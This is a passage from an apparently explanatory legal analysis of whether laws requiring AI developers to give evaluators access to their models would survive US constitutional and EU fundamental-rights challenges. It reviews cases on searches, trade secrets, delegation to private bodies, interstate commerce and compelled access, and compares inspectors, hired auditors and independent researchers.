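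PhRMA (2026) seems to exaggerate when it tells the Court that, under *Stolfi*, a drug company can never claim compensation for its trade secrets. Koh rejected a challenge that covered every possible publication under the Oregon law, and she wrote that companies' expectations would depend on the secret and the public interest involved. A company could still object when Oregon published a particular secret.

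If PhRMA won on both issues, states would find it harder to make developers publish explanations, and AB 2013 might be struck down. A requirement for confidential testing would be safer from legal challenge, since developers would neither publish an explanation nor lose a secret. The appeals court was also considering xAI's case, and CAIDP, in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), expected an opinion by the end of the year. Neither court seems to have ruled by early December.

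### Private auditors and public power

Tarn might also object that a private firm shouldn't have government power over it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court was especially troubled that the law gave this power to private companies whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors.

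A private body can lawfully help a government agency as long as the agency makes the final decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold an arrangement in which a private company helps run a federal fund for telephone and internet service. The company calculates what the fund will need, but the Federal Communications Commission approves the figures and sets the charge.

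The Illinois auditor does even less than that company. She writes a report, but only the Attorney General can sue, and only a court can impose a penalty. An independent verification organisation under the FRONTIER Act would have more influence because it would judge the safeguards themselves, but it would need a government licence and could not suspend a model. Tarn's objection therefore looks weak in both cases.

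A challenge to the delegation of power to a private body would be much stronger if that body could stop a model's release on its own authority. Before *Consumers' Research*, appeals courts had split over whether a private authority could enforce federal horse-racing rules, so this kind of power is risky even with some government supervision. A law should also exclude auditors with ties to a developer's competitors. Tarn could reasonably compare an evaluator who owned shares in a rival to the coal producers in *Carter*.

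### Can one state regulate the whole industry?

Illinois would be auditing a developer that might train its models in Texas and have no employees in Illinois. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, and he named interstate commerce as one of the grounds.

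The Supreme Court made such cases hard to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers had to change their barns or give up the California market. They argued that California was regulating farms in Iowa. The Court upheld the law, which treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike. It rejected the idea that large effects in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid.

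The Illinois Act also treats local and out-of-state developers alike. An audit probably costs a large developer less than new barns cost a pig farmer. A court can still strike down a law whose burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, and Tarn could argue that audits by many states would be wasteful and would spread its secrets among too many people. But judges seem reluctant to weigh burdens against benefits after *Ross*, and Illinois could point to the people in Chicago whom a dangerous model might harm.

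A developer with no customers or other connection in Illinois would have a better case, since the state would be regulating business done entirely elsewhere. Tarn sells its model in Illinois, so it can't make that argument.

### Fundamental rights in the EU

If the Commission ordered access, Tarn could rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 7 protects private life, the home and communications, and EU judges have partly extended it to business premises. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. An EU law can limit any of these rights if it leaves the essence of the right intact, serves a recognised public interest and interferes no more than necessary.

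The Court of Justice has allowed a form of compelled access under this test. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), Sky had paid for the exclusive right to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law required Sky to let other channels broadcast short extracts and to charge them no more than the direct cost of providing access to the signal. The Court decided that the public's interest in news outweighed Sky's freedom to charge more. Tarn has invested far more in its model, but evaluators bound to secrecy would take less from Tarn than rival channels took from Sky by broadcasting extracts.

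The Court has also let the Commission inspect companies against their will. In 1987 Hoechst, a German chemical company, refused to admit inspectors who were investigating a suspected cartel. In 1989 the Court upheld the inspection and the daily penalties for refusing it. It added that the law must protect companies from arbitrary or disproportionate inspections.

*Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015) is the EU's nearest counterpart to *Patel*, but the outcome was different. The Court held that the Commission did not need a judge's permission before inspecting the railway company, because judges could review the inspection fully afterwards. However, the Court annulled the two later inspection decisions because of how the first inspection was carried out. Officials had told the inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint against the company, and the inspectors found documents about it while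 they were supposed to be looking for something else.

Under the same reasoning, the Commission could not use a biological-weapons evaluation as a pretext to look for copyright violations. Tarn therefore has reason to read the stated purpose of an access decision carefully.

Trade-secret law would not give Tarn a right to refuse either. The EU's trade secrets directive allows laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities. Authorities face more limits on publishing those secrets, but a company that objects must explain what it wants to protect. PTC Therapeutics, the company that Jacob Gunvalson's family sued, tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report on its Duchenne drug. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that such reports are not presumed confidential as a whole. PTC had to show how releasing particular passages would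 harm it, and it had not done so.

Tarn's logs may contain customers' private conversations, which deserve more protection than the company's own secrets. When Facebook challenged the Commission's broad request for documents in 2020, the president of the EU's General Court temporarily required the Commission to put sensitive personal documents in a virtual data room before using them. Tarn could ask for similar treatment. A court is therefore more likely to add conditions to an access decision, or annul a badly justified one, than to strike down Article 92.

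### Inspectors, hired auditors and researchers

A legislature can reduce most of these risks by choosing carefully who gets access. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong Tarn's objections to three possible laws would be, assuming evaluators must protect confidential information.

| Objection | Government inspector | Auditor the developer must hire | Any qualified researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
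| Unreasonable search | Strong without a prior hearing, weak with one | Weak | Strong without a prior hearing |
| Taking of property | Weak | Weak | Strong for entry to premises, moderate for remote access |
| Compelled speech | Weak | Moderate if the developer must publish the report | Weak |
| Private use of public power | None | Weak if the auditor only reports | Moderate if researchers decide what to open |
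| Burden on interstate commerce, for a state law | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| EU fundamental rights | Weak, apart from excessive demands | Weak | Moderate without vetting by a regulator |

Case law most strongly supports access for a government inspector, since courts have decades of experience with officials who enter factories and read confidential files without disclosing what they learn. The law authorizing her access should let Tarn challenge a demand before penalties start, limit her to a stated purpose, and punish her if she leaks what she sees. With these safeguards, even a duty to give her access to the weights would probably survive a court challenge.

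Requiring Tarn to hire an auditor is nearly as safe legally, and safer in one respect, because nobody from the government enters the building. Many companies already have to pay accountants to audit them. A court is more likely to strike down the requirement if the auditor can give Tarn orders, or if Tarn must present the auditor's conclusions as its own. A state that wanted the public to see the report could publish it itself, after giving Tarn time to ask a judge to protect particular secrets.

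A law that gave any qualified researcher access to Tarn's models would face the strongest legal challenge in the US. The researcher chooses her own project and works for neither the government nor Tarn. If the law let her into Tarn's offices, she would closely resemble the union organisers in *Cedar Point*, and the exception for safety inspections might not cover her. If it gave her a copy of the weights, Tarn could argue that the state had given the company's most valuable secret to a member of the public.

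A duty to give researchers access would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge in Europe. Amazon argued that its duties under the Digital Services Act, including the duty to share data with vetted researchers, violated its rights to property, business freedom and confidentiality. The General Court rejected these arguments in November 2025, partly because the researchers have to meet strict conditions on security and confidentiality. Amazon said it would appeal.

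An American legislature could copy those conditions, require the weights to stay on Tarn's machines, and let Tarn take objections to a judge before the researcher started work. Tarn might still claim compensation for the computing power and staff time the researcher used, but the state could pay for those.
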